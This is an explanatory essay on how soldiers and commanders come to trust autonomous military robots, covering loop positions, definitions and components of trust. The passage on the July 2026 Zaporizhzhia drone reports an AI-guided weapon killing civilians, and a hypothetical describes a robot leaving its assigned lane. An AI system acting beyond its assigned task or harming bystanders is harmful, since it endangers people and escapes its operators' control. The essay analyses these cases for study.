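# Human Trust in Autonomous Military Robots: What It Is, What It Is Made Of, and Why It Must Be Calibrated

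## Unmanned military systems and the people who depend on them

An unmanned system is a vehicle or robot with no person aboard. People control some of these machines from a distance, while others act partly or wholly by themselves. Armed forces use them to watch, search, carry supplies, clear bombs and attack, and have gradually let software make choices that pilots or soldiers used to make. The people who work with these machines must therefore decide how much to depend on them. Psychologists and engineers study that decision as a matter of trust, which is roughly the attitude that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would do harm. People leave useful machines idle when they trust them too little, but trusting them too much can get someone killed.

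### The main kinds of unmanned system

Unmanned aircraft, or drones, are the most familiar unmanned military systems. By 2016 the US military had more than 11,000 of them, about 40 percent of all its aircraft, according to the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice. A typical task is surveillance, in which a drone circles over a road or town for hours and sends video to people on the ground.

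Ground robots run on tracks or wheels and are typically used for bomb disposal. The robot rolls up to a suspected roadside bomb and places a charge beside it for a controlled explosion while its crew stays at a distance. Opponents adapt to these robots. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) includes a photograph of a technician in a protective suit approaching a culvert on foot to inspect it, because someone had dropped a cement block in front of it to keep robots out.

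Unmanned vessels travel on or under the water, and navies use them to clear sea mines. In 2016, the US Navy used an undersea vehicle that searched for mines by itself and a second vehicle, steered remotely from a crewed ship in the minefield, that disposed of them.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target and explodes. One example is the Kargu, made by the Turkish company STM. A soldier might send it over a ridge to hit a vehicle on the far side. STM says a person can fly the Kargu by hand or leave it to find and strike targets using computer vision, according to *AI: Seek and Destroy*, a study of the autonomous weapons industry (Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli, 2026).

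Armed quadrupeds are four-legged robots about the size of a large dog, with a gun mounted on the back. They are the newest of these machines and still uncommon. A typical task is to enter a building ahead of the infantry, climbing stairs and rubble that would stop a wheeled robot, and show the soldiers outside what is there.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person directs the machine throughout. The American MQ-1 Predator, a large surveillance and attack drone, needed a pilot on the ground, and The National Interest's *The Pentagon Worries That We Don't Trust Our Drones* compares it to a remote-controlled aircraft. Both sides in Ukraine also use remote control to fly small "first person view" drones, whose operators see the target through the drone's camera in real time. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN human rights mission in Ukraine, said at a UN briefing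 in Geneva in July 2026 that the widespread use of these drones was a cause of civilian casualties.

Automation replaces some of the operator's actions with fixed rules, such as a rule that a drone flies straight back to base if it loses its radio link. In 2016 the Defense Science Board reserved the word "autonomy" for systems that can put together different courses of action and select among them, using their knowledge of the world, themselves and the situation. A drone that lost its link would be acting autonomously in that task if it used its remaining fuel and the weather on each route to pick one of three landing sites.

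Four years earlier, in 2012, the Defense Science Board had defined autonomy more loosely, as a capability that makes an action automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing. By that definition, the simple return to base counts too. Both reports treat autonomy as something people delegate within limits. In 2012 the Board also urged the Pentagon to stop sorting machines into "levels of autonomy". An aircraft may hold its altitude without help, propose a route for approval and leave the camera to a person, all at the same time, so no single level describes it. It makes more sense to ask how much autonomy a machine has in a particular task.

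Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence either, as Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told reporters at a UN Geneva (2026) press briefing in August. Ships have long carried guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR, which dates from 1979, was a seabed mine that released a torpedo when its sensors confirmed a submarine within range. Under the broad definition current in UN talks, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Carrer and colleagues object that this definition puts the mine in the same class as a drone that classifies what its camera sees. They have a point about the technology, but what matters most to the people nearby is that nobody reviews the individual attack by either weapon.

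### One mission, three positions for the human

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack by where that person is relative to a "loop" of finding a target, deciding and acting. Suppose a battalion sends a small armed drone to destroy a rocket launcher hidden in a wood fifteen kilometres away. The drone has to fly to the wood, search it, pick out something that looks like a launcher, and attack.

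With a human *in* the loop, the drone may fly the route by itself, and its software may draw a box around a likely launcher on the operator's screen. The drone then waits while the operator considers whether the shape could be a logging truck or one of the battalion's own vehicles, and orders the strike or rejects it. If the radio link fails before the operator answers, the drone does not attack. Once the operator orders a strike, the drone may still steer itself through the final dive. Soldiers in Ukraine already use machine vision for this "last mile", after a pilot has picked the target.

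With a human *on* the loop, the drone selects the launcher and begins its attack without waiting for approval. The operator watches and can call it off, so doing nothing amounts to consent. If the drone starts its dive 600 metres from the target and flies at 30 metres per second, the operator has 20 seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, and less if they are also watching three other drones. If the link breaks, the operator can no longer stop the attack, and it will continue unless the designers have made the drone abandon it whenever it loses contact.

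With a human *out of* the loop, people make all their decisions before launch. They enter the search area, the kind of target and perhaps a time limit, and nobody watches what follows. Meanwhile, the battalion's knowledge of the wood can go out of date. In UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, an account of the same August briefing, Gisel says that combatants may surrender or be wounded, which protects them from attack, and that civilians may enter the area.

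Carrer and colleagues match the three positions to terms in a 2023 US Department of Defense policy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has chosen, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets a person monitor it and intervene, and an autonomous weapon needs no intervention once activated. These labels concern the choice of target. The drone in the example could navigate by itself in every version of the mission, and an observer on the ground could not have told the versions apart.

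### Autonomy in the field in late 2026

In 2016 the Defense Science Board wrote that the vast majority of US unmanned systems were remotely operated. The war in Ukraine has since pushed both armies to automate more of the work, partly because drone pilots have become prime targets. In September 2025 Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relayed a Wall Street Journal account of a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position.

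In the most serious reported case, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. No human pilot was guiding it, Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to the Ukrainian officers and experts he interviewed, people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

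The drones had cameras but no antennas, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the article, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This rules out a pilot on a radio link, but the drone could still have been flying to preset coordinates, which requires no antenna either. The onboard computer, a commercial Nvidia module costing a few hundred dollars, is stronger evidence of autonomous targeting. Ukrainian officials said that its contents were unencrypted and included terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of module from photographs of two other wrecked drones. The account of the code comes from only one side in the war, though Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called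 the module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The UN was more guarded. On 25 August, the day after the Times report, Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, issued a joint appeal for new rules, which the ICRC published in full. It warned that machines were close to choosing human targets on their own, which it called "a moral red line". The appeal did not mention Zaporizhzhia, and at that day's UN Geneva briefing neither the UN disarmament official nor Gisel would comment on the case. Gisel said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target human beings. That statement is compatible with Kramer's account, in which the software was looking for propane tanks and the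 dead were bystanders. OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, records that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed deep concern about the reported deaths. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that a UN arms conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

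Such drones remained experimental in the summer of 2026. Meduza notes that until then armies had used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine was also testing, in Russian-annexed Crimea, systems that select targets independently, and no deaths from them had been reported by late August.

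### Who has to trust the machine

The operator directs the machine, supervises it or works beside it. An operator far from the front may risk little beyond the mission and an expensive aircraft. A bomb-disposal technician risks much more, because if the robot fails, somebody may have to walk to the bomb. The operator sees more than anyone else involved, including live video, the machine's position, its battery level, the state of the link and perhaps a box around a suspected target. The screen rarely shows why the software drew the box. The Defense Science Board observed in 2016 that a machine may use different sensors and data from its human partners, and that its "reasoning" may be strikingly different from theirs. The operator and the machine can therefore agree on a target for entirely different reasons, and the operator will not find out until a case where they disagree.

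The commander who authorises the machine's use is responsible for the result. The commander may lose the mission and the soldiers whose safety depended on the machine if it fails, or may have to explain an unlawful killing if it attacks the wrong people. Commanders usually see little of the machine at first hand, so they rely on test results, its record on earlier missions and their operators' reports. Software that keeps learning makes this harder because the machine changes after it is tested. The Defense Science Board suggested giving human teammates a training history for each such system, so that they could judge what to expect from it as a new unit does from a soldier's rank and service record.

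Among military personnel, the troops near an armed robot face the most danger from it and have the least information about it. A rifle squad advancing behind the robot can see where it moves and where its gun points. But the squad normally has no screen, took no part in the decision to send the robot, and may not know whether a person is controlling it at that moment. In 2012, the Defense Science Board linked friendly-fire deaths to new kinds of failure in more autonomous platforms. Civilians face the same danger with even less information, and nobody asks them whether they are willing to depend on the robot.

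### Why the Pentagon came to see trust as an obstacle

When the Defense Science Board began its 2012 study, the US armed forces were not making full use of several autonomous functions that worked, including automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, path planning and return to base after a lost link. The Board blamed poor design, weak coordination of research and the rush to get machines to Iraq and Afghanistan, where units often first learned to use them in combat. It summed up the difficulties of commanders and operators as a lack of trust that the autonomous functions would work as intended in all situations. Some military leaders also pictured computers taking uncontrolled action, which the Board considered a misperception. The Board treated distrust as a barrier, as one would expect given that the Pentagon had asked for ways to use autonomy more aggressively. But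 operators had good reason for caution, because the Board also found that many current designs were brittle, meaning that they worked in the expected conditions and failed outside them, and that the autonomous functions already in use had bypassed formal testing because of the demands of war.

By 2016 the Defense Science Board was calling trust "core" to the wider adoption of autonomous systems. It argued that experience from industry would not settle the matter, because a warehouse robot works in a space its owner has arranged for it, while a military robot goes into unprepared places against opponents who try to deceive or destroy it. The study listed six barriers to trust: the gap between human and machine reasoning, the problem of systems that learn, clumsy interfaces, poor mutual understanding of goals, the machine's lack of awareness of itself and its surroundings, and behaviour that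 people cannot easily observe, predict, correct or audit afterwards. The Board wanted designers to build systems that perform reliably in their intended missions and let people check, during a mission, whether a system is still within the conditions it can handle. The second requirement is harder to meet. A system can easily report a low battery, but a drone receiving a false GPS signal may have no indication that anything is wrong, and its operator's map will show it on course even if it is not.

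## What it means to trust a machine

When a drone reports a false position, its operator may keep relying on it because she believes the map, because her orders leave her no choice, or because it has never occurred to her that the map could be wrong. In everyday speech, she trusts the drone in all three cases. Researchers want a narrower definition but have not agreed on one. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for people who test US defence systems, puts the number of definitions of trust in technology at more than a hundred. Researchers mostly use a handful of these, which differ mainly in whether trust is something a person believes, feels, intends or does.

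### Belief, attitude, intention and act

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), sorted definitions of trust using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this framework, beliefs about a thing produce an attitude towards it, which is an evaluation that includes some feeling. The attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. A soldier might believe that a mine-clearing robot finds nearly every mine, feel comfortable depending on it, intend to walk behind it, and then do so. But any step can fail to lead to the next. If the robot takes twenty minutes to set up and she has five, she will cross the minefield without it, however much she trusts it.

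The definition that Lee and See found most widely used treats trust as an intention. It comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about managers and employees. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Their main addition was vulnerability, which means that a person who trusts accepts that she could lose something that matters. They also separated the willingness to take a risk from the act of taking it. A supervisor may be willing to give an employee an important account, but she risks nothing until she hands it over. In their model, people take that risk when their trust in the other party exceeds the risk they see in the situation.

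Three years later, Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998) compared how several disciplines used the word "trust" in *Not so different after all*. They defined it as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they have positive expectations of someone else's intentions or behaviour. They said that trust is neither a behaviour nor a choice, though it can cause both and result from both. The same definition opens *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, part of an ethics tool produced with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

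Lee and See placed trust one step before intention, defining it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They separated the two because intention also depends on the person's workload and her confidence in her own skill, so a researcher who labels intention "trust" cannot tell what trust contributed. Their agent can also be a machine, whereas Mayer and colleagues had limited their definition to parties that the truster sees as acting of their own volition. Others place trust earlier still. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) quotes a definition of trust as a belief that the other party will act in a way that reduces the risk the truster has taken.

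By contrast, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), a survey experiment with senior US officers, defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. Lushenko took this definition from behavioural economics, partly because an experimenter can measure and test a decision, and he notes that the US Department of Defense has adopted a similar one. He also admits that users may expect too much of a machine, in which case what he calls trust may amount to reliance or over-reliance.

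People may not experience trust as so neatly divided. In her lectures *Trust*, the philosopher Annette Baier argued that it involves belief, feeling and will all at once, and has a "feel" that people notice most when they leave a safe neighbourhood for a tense one. But anyone trying to explain why a soldier used a robot has to keep the parts separate, because in military life one is often present without the others.

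### A soldier behind a robot she doubts

Suppose an officer orders a soldier to cross a suspected minefield behind a tracked robot that finds and destroys mines. Two days earlier, the soldier saw the same robot miss a practice mine, and she thinks it may well miss another. She follows it anyway, stepping in its tracks. Her life depends on the robot at every step, so she relies on it, but it would be odd to say she trusts it.

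Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so by their definition she relies on the robot without trusting it. If trust is a belief, she still does not trust the robot, because she does not believe it will protect her. She does not trust it by Rousseau and colleagues' definition either, because she intends to accept the danger but lacks the positive expectation that trust requires.

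The soldier is willing to be vulnerable, at least in the sense that she steps into the lane. But the definition by Mayer and colleagues requires that willingness to rest on an expectation about the other party, and hers rests on an order. They described similar cases in offices, where an employee cooperates with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, or because the employee has no alternative. The soldier's case is harder to fit with their rule about when people take risks, because she takes a very large risk with hardly any trust. To keep the rule, one would have to count the punishment for disobedience among the risks she is weighing.

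Lushenko's definition fits this case awkwardly. The officer decided to use the robot and the soldier decided at most to obey, so on a strict reading she does not trust it. But a researcher who records only whether soldiers use the robot will count her among those who trust it. Under some other definitions, it is a contradiction to say that she relies on the robot without trusting it. Rezaei Khavas quotes one that equates trust with relying on others not to act against one's well-being, and Lee and See mention authors who define trust as the state of being at risk. On those definitions, she trusts the robot as soon as she enters the lane.

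People can rely on a machine without trusting it. Razin and Alexander cite experiments suggesting that, under enough stress, people will follow a robot into deadly situations even when they neither trust it nor think it competent. They also describe operators who rely on a system because they have too much work to do anything else. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, reviews research in which a robot's errors lowered people's ratings of its trustworthiness without changing whether they followed its advice.

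Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, tried to clear up the confusion by joining the attitude to the intention. In their model, a person decides whether to make herself vulnerable to a machine by weighing her opinion of it against the gains and losses she expects without it. They use "trust" for the intention to be vulnerable and call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". The model explains some choices that would otherwise look foolish. A driver may judge an outdated navigation system accurately and still follow it because she thinks even less of her own sense of direction. But this use of "trust" can obscure a soldier's low opinion of a robot. If she would follow the bad robot through a minefield without any order, just because the alternative is uncleared ground, she trusts it by this definition. Her commander needs to know that she thinks poorly of it, and Lee and See's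 use of "trust" for the attitude makes that clear.

### Trustworthiness, reliability and confidence

Razin and Alexander describe trustworthiness as a property of the robot and trust as a property of the person. A robot can be trustworthy even if nobody in the unit trusts it enough to take it out of its crate.

Trustworthiness involves more than reliability, which engineers can express as a number. *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* gives the engineering definition of reliability as the probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time. Suppose the robot finds 95 percent of mines. If a lane contains ten mines, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the next, the probability that the robot finds all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Despite the robot's high detection rate, the soldier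 following it would have about a 40 percent chance of walking down a lane that still contains a live mine.

The "given conditions" matter just as much. A robot that detects metal may be very reliable against steel mines and nearly useless against plastic ones. It is not trustworthy in a field of plastic mines, even if it works as designed. Razin and Alexander make the same point about a system that performs one task with 93 percent accuracy when its operator needs it to perform another. Even perfect predictability would not make a system trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues use the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff tell him nothing because they know exactly what he will do.

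Confidence is harder to separate from trust because people use the words interchangeably. Mayer and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Someone who leaves home every morning without thinking of taking a weapon is confident. She trusts only if she has considered the alternatives, knows that others may disappoint her, and still leaves unarmed. A soldier on her fortieth uneventful crossing may have moved from trust to confidence without noticing, and an observer could not tell the difference.

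Self-confidence is distinct from trust in a machine, and it strongly affects reliance. Lewis and colleagues describe research in which the only predictor of whether people relied on automation was the gap between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. An expert in clearing mines by hand might therefore leave the robot idle even if she trusts it more than anyone else in her unit does.

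### Uncertainty and something to lose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* observes that trust needs uncertainty because a guarantee would make it pointless. If the soldier knew that the robot could not miss a mine, she would know that she was safe and would not need to trust it. In practice nobody knows this. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a machine is too complicated to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation.

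Trust also requires something at stake. On a training lane with dummy mines, the soldier may not know whether the robot will find them all. She can have an opinion about its chances, but a missed mine won't hurt her, so walking behind the robot is no evidence that she trusts it.

Supervision reduces how much trust a person needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, beyond some point, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. A soldier who sweeps every metre behind the robot with her own detector relies mostly on the detector. An operator who has to approve each strike needs less trust in a drone's choice of targets than a commander who launches it and cannot call it back.

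For Mayer and colleagues, trust requires another party as well as uncertainty and danger. A farmer who plants a crop will lose money if the rain fails, and nobody can be sure it will come. The farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party in the relationship. Much philosophy bears on whether a robot is more like a colleague or more like the weather in this respect.

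### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) gives the best-known answer, which is dependence on other people's good will. In Baier's example, people who learn that someone has been poisoning food in the local shop may have no choice but to keep buying it. They can rely on security guards to frighten poisoners off and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits, but they no longer trust, because they no longer depend on other people's good will. Reliance also differs from trust when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they had only relied on his habits.

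The argument against trusting machines is that trust is a kind of reliance that can be betrayed, and only a being with a will can betray anyone, because betrayal means failing to show good will where another person depended on it. The mine-clearing robot has no will, so although it can disappoint the soldier, and even kill her, she can no more trust it than she can trust an alarm clock. In a 1996 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones likewise concluded that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents. She interpreted "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, and she allowed that an agent might be "natural or artificial". Her view therefore leaves room for trust in some future machine, though hardly in one built to clear mines.

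The argument is weakest in its assumption that trust requires good will. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them, so good will may not be necessary. It may not be sufficient either, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out these objections and several replies. Zac Cogley, for instance, proposed that the truster must believe the other person *owes* her good will. This answers the trickster objection but does not explain how anyone could trust a robot, which cannot owe anyone anything. Other philosophers disregard motives and treat trust as a judgement that relying on someone carries little risk. On that view people can trust robots, but relying on Kant's timekeeping also counts as trust, and critics object that this removes the distinction between trust and reliance.

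Another part of Baier's account applies better to machines. She treats trusting as entrusting: one person puts something valuable in another's care and leaves them some discretion over how to look after it. A person can fail that trust by doing too much. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He means well but is untrustworthy as a babysitter. A robot with some autonomy can fail in a similar way. If it leaves the lane to investigate a stronger signal thirty metres away, the soldier may be left standing on uncleared ground even though every component is working perfectly. The operator can judge whether the robot keeps within the limits of the task she gave it without assuming it has good or bad intentions.

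### How people respond to machines

Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but they argue that it embodies the intentions of its designers. They add that users tend to credit machines with motives as they become more sophisticated and take on human features such as speech. Their case rests mostly on evidence that people form an attitude towards a machine, which changes with the machine's performance and helps to predict their use of it.

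In an experiment published in 2000, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan compared trust in human and machine partners. Participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew that an automatic controller would take over, while others thought another operator would, although it was always the same controller. In both groups, trust fell quickly when the partner's performance declined. Trust predicted delegation to the machine better than delegation to the supposed human. Only people who thought they had a human partner were influenced by what the partner might think of them, which is consistent with Baier's account. They were more likely to hand over the pump if they suspected that the partner did not think them trustworthy.

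Other work also suggests that trust in machines partly resembles trust in people. Lee and See cite a study of brain activity during a cooperation game, in which one region responded to both cooperative people and cooperative computers, while another responded only to people. They also report that an equation by Lee and Moray, which describes how trust changes over time, accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance on automation.

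According to Lewis and colleagues, some critics call "trust in automation" an unfalsifiable "folk model", roughly a vague everyday notion that can explain any result after the fact. The criticism has some force, because most studies have compared a machine's reliability with how much people used it, often without measuring trust. If reliability were enough to predict use, the concept of trust would not be needed to explain use. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the concept is useful only if something besides performance affects trust, and they found that the evidence for this was mostly correlations between questionnaire answers and use.

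An experiment in Lee and See's review offers somewhat better support. People usually respond more slowly to a warning system after it has given false alarms. In the experiment, a rumour that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. The rumour did not change the machine's record, so the difference must have come from what people thought of the machine.

These experiments don't refute Baier. They show that people have an attitude to machines that works much like trust, whereas she asked what makes trust different from other ways of depending on someone. By her account, a soldier who felt betrayed by a robot would be mistaken about what kind of thing it is. The soldier might still refuse to walk behind it the next day, and an army that wants to know why will have to study that feeling.

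### What depends on the answer

The dispute's consequences are clearest after something goes wrong. If the robot cannot betray anyone, then when it misses a mine, the soldier can only accuse people of betrayal, such as a manufacturer who knew about the plastic mines and kept quiet, or an officer who had read the test results and gave the order anyway. She may have trusted these people in Baier's full sense, so she needs evidence about them as well as about the robot. Trials can show how many mines the robot finds, but not whether the people reporting the results were honest or cared if she got across.

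Armed forces also have to decide whether to aim for trust or dependability. According to Razin and Alexander, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI makes trust the desired end state, including trust among soldiers, their leaders and the American public. The UK Ministry of Defence called its 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?* summarises the directive as requiring qualified staff, systems whose operators can understand and predict them, and assessment throughout a system's life. The choice of word may have meant little to the officials involved, but the goals differ. An organisation can raise trust with a better robot or with better publicity, but publicity does not make the robot more dependable. Dependability may also be too modest a goal for some machines. The same page reports the view of Heather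 Roff and David Danks that weapons able to adapt call for something closer to trust between people.

Finally, a commander who takes use of the robot as a sign of trust will misjudge the soldier in the minefield. Lewis and colleagues note that when company policy or regulations force operators to use automation they distrust, some "creatively disable" it. A squad could do much the same by sending the robot ahead as ordered and then probing the lane by hand. The log would show the robot in daily use, and the commander would have to ask the soldiers to learn that none of them trusts it.

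## The elements of trust

Soldiers may distrust the same robot for different reasons. One may have seen it fail, another may be unable to predict what it will do next, and a third may think it was designed for different terrain. Repairs would reassure only the first soldier. Psychologists and engineers have therefore tried to divide trust into the separate judgements behind it, and have produced many lists that use different words for similar things.

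The lists are easier to compare when applied to a single machine. Suppose a bomb-disposal technician has a radio-controlled tracked robot with a camera and a gripping arm. She drives it to a suspicious bag at the roadside and marks the bag on her screen. The robot's software then calculates how to move the arm and how hard to grip, and she has to decide whether to let it lift the bag.

### From people to machines

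Mayer and colleagues, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, also asked what makes one person seem trustworthy to another. Earlier writers had named between one and ten characteristics, and Mayer and colleagues reduced these to three. *Ability* is the set of skills that lets someone get things done in a particular area, so a manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with a call to an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the other person seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A colleague who always puts profit first is consistent, but most people would not say he has integrity. Aristotle similarly held that a speaker's credibility depends on intelligence, character and goodwill.

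A person can have some of these qualities and lack others. In an example from the same paper, a junior employee considers confiding in a senior manager who is expert and honest but has no attachment to her. If she admits a mistake, he may use the information to help the company at her expense. A kind but incompetent manager might tell the wrong person and damage her career just as badly. A serious lack of any one quality can therefore undermine trust, although Mayer and colleagues did not specify how low each can fall before this happens.

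The idea of ability applies easily to a robot. The technician can ask whether the arm is strong enough to lift the bag, and she knows that an arm that lifts bags well may be useless for opening car doors. It is much less clear what integrity or benevolence would mean for a robot.

Lee and See addressed this with three terms that Lee and Moray introduced for automation in 1992. *Performance* is what the machine does, including its past record. *Process* is how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation and the operator can understand them. *Purpose* is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for something they intended. The technician might know that the robot completed 48 of its last 50 lifts, that it tightens its grip when it senses the load slipping, and that its makers designed it for bags and boxes on firm ground. If the bag is soaked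 and lying in a ditch, the last two facts can help her judge the lift, because 48 successes on dry roads are a poor guide.

Lee and See fitted fourteen earlier lists into this scheme by matching ability to performance, integrity to process and benevolence to purpose, but only the first match is close. People show integrity by keeping to their principles even when this puts them at a disadvantage, whereas an algorithm can suit a task perfectly even if its manufacturer lied about the test results. Purpose, meaning whether a tool fits a job, also differs from benevolence, which is about what someone wants for the truster. Lee and See acknowledged that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, and for machines they substituted the designers' intentions.

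That substitution works as long as the designers wanted what the operator wants. Suppose they programmed the robot to drop its load and drive home when its battery runs low, because the army had complained about losing expensive robots. The robot would be doing what its makers intended, but the technician would have to walk to the bag herself. Learning the robot's purpose should lower her trust in it, at least when the battery is half empty.

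There is some evidence that knowing how a machine works affects trust separately from its record. Lewis and colleagues report that faults usually reduce trust when they surprise people, but not necessarily when people know about them beforehand. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, describes a similar case in which controllers had come to rely on an alarm that warns of aircraft getting too close to each other, despite its known reliability problems. The review concluded that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limitations and can clearly see its benefits.

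Operators also use one kind of knowledge to guess at another. A technician who has watched fifty lifts forms a theory of how the robot's grip works, and one who has read the manual predicts how the lifts will go. Lee and See argue that trust is more robust when it is based on several kinds of knowledge. If the robot's arm jerks, a technician who knows only its record cannot tell whether the next lift is safe, but one who knows that a nearby radio jammer makes the arm jerk can move the jammer and continue.

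### Two longer-established lists

Bonnie Muir, who studied operators of simulated industrial plants in Toronto, borrowed her terms for trust in machines from research on couples. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had proposed in 1985 that trust in a partner consists of *predictability*, *dependability* and *faith*. For a bomb-disposal technician working with a robot, predictability is about specific behaviour, such as whether the robot's arm does the same thing each time she gives the same command. Dependability is her judgement of the robot as a whole, based on that behaviour, such as that it holds on to things. Faith extends her trust to cases for which she has no evidence. She needs a good deal of it, because bomb-makers change their designs and the next device may be unlike any the robot has handled. Researchers still disagree about the order in which the three develop.

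Muir also found that belief in a machine's competence, or how well it does its job, best captured what operators meant when they said they trusted it. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, which she wrote with Neville Moray, likewise found that operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. The plant was simulated, however, so a failure could not hurt anyone.

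Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew up a longer list of seven attributes for military command and control in the 1980s and restated it in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019). Five belong to the machine: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness (coping with variations of the task), understandability, and "explication of intent" (telling the user what it will do next). The other two belong to the user. They are familiarity and dependence (how much she needs the machine, given the other ways of doing the job).

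| What the technician asks about the robot | Lee and See | Mayer and colleagues | Muir | Sheridan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it lift this bag without dropping it? | Performance | Ability | Predictability, competence | Reliability, usefulness, robustness |
| How does it choose its grip, and does that suit this bag? | Process | Integrity | Dependability | Understandability, explication of intent |
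| Did its makers build it for this kind of job? | Purpose | Benevolence | Faith | No direct equivalent |
| How well does she know it, and what else could she use? | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent | Familiarity, dependence |

The rows match only roughly. Sheridan pairs predictability with understandability, reasoning that people can foresee what a machine will do if they understand how it works. But the technician may have learned that the arm always drifts to the left without knowing why, which is a reason to keep predictability under performance. Dependence differs from the other elements because it is not an opinion of the robot. It helps to explain reliance but reveals little about trust.

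Sheridan does not rank his attributes, because he thinks their importance depends entirely on context. Reliability is almost all that matters in the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but a buyer may return an espresso machine that works perfectly because it is ugly. Sheridan also hypothesizes, without data, that people will judge more intelligent machines by six moral standards from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, including care, fairness and loyalty. Rezaei Khavas describes a related proposal that splits trust in robots into a performance part (reliable and capable) and a moral part (sincere and ethical), with the proviso that some parts will be irrelevant to some robots. A robot that displays a firm grip when its sensor has failed could arguably be called insincere, but knowing which sensor failed would be more useful to a technician.

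How these elements combine matters in practice. In *Technology Trust*, Anderson and Mun propose giving bomb-disposal robots a score modelled on the US Marine Corps fitness test, with up to 100 points each for hardware, algorithms and communication links. A robot with perfect hardware and algorithms but a poor radio link might score 100, 100 and 20, a total of 220. A robot that scored 70 in every category would rank lower, with 210, even though it would still respond to its operator from the far end of a street and the other would not. Adding the points assumes that strength in one element makes up for weakness in another, whereas Mayer and colleagues thought that a single weakness could destroy trust. A minimum score in each category would avoid this problem.

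### What the operator and the situation contribute

Two technicians can trust the same robot, with the same record, to different degrees. In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir published the best-known attempt to explain why, based on 101 papers containing 127 studies, by Sheridan's count. They distinguished *dispositional* trust, which a person brings to machines in general; *situational* trust, which depends on the circumstances; and *learned* trust, which comes from experience and knowledge of the machine.

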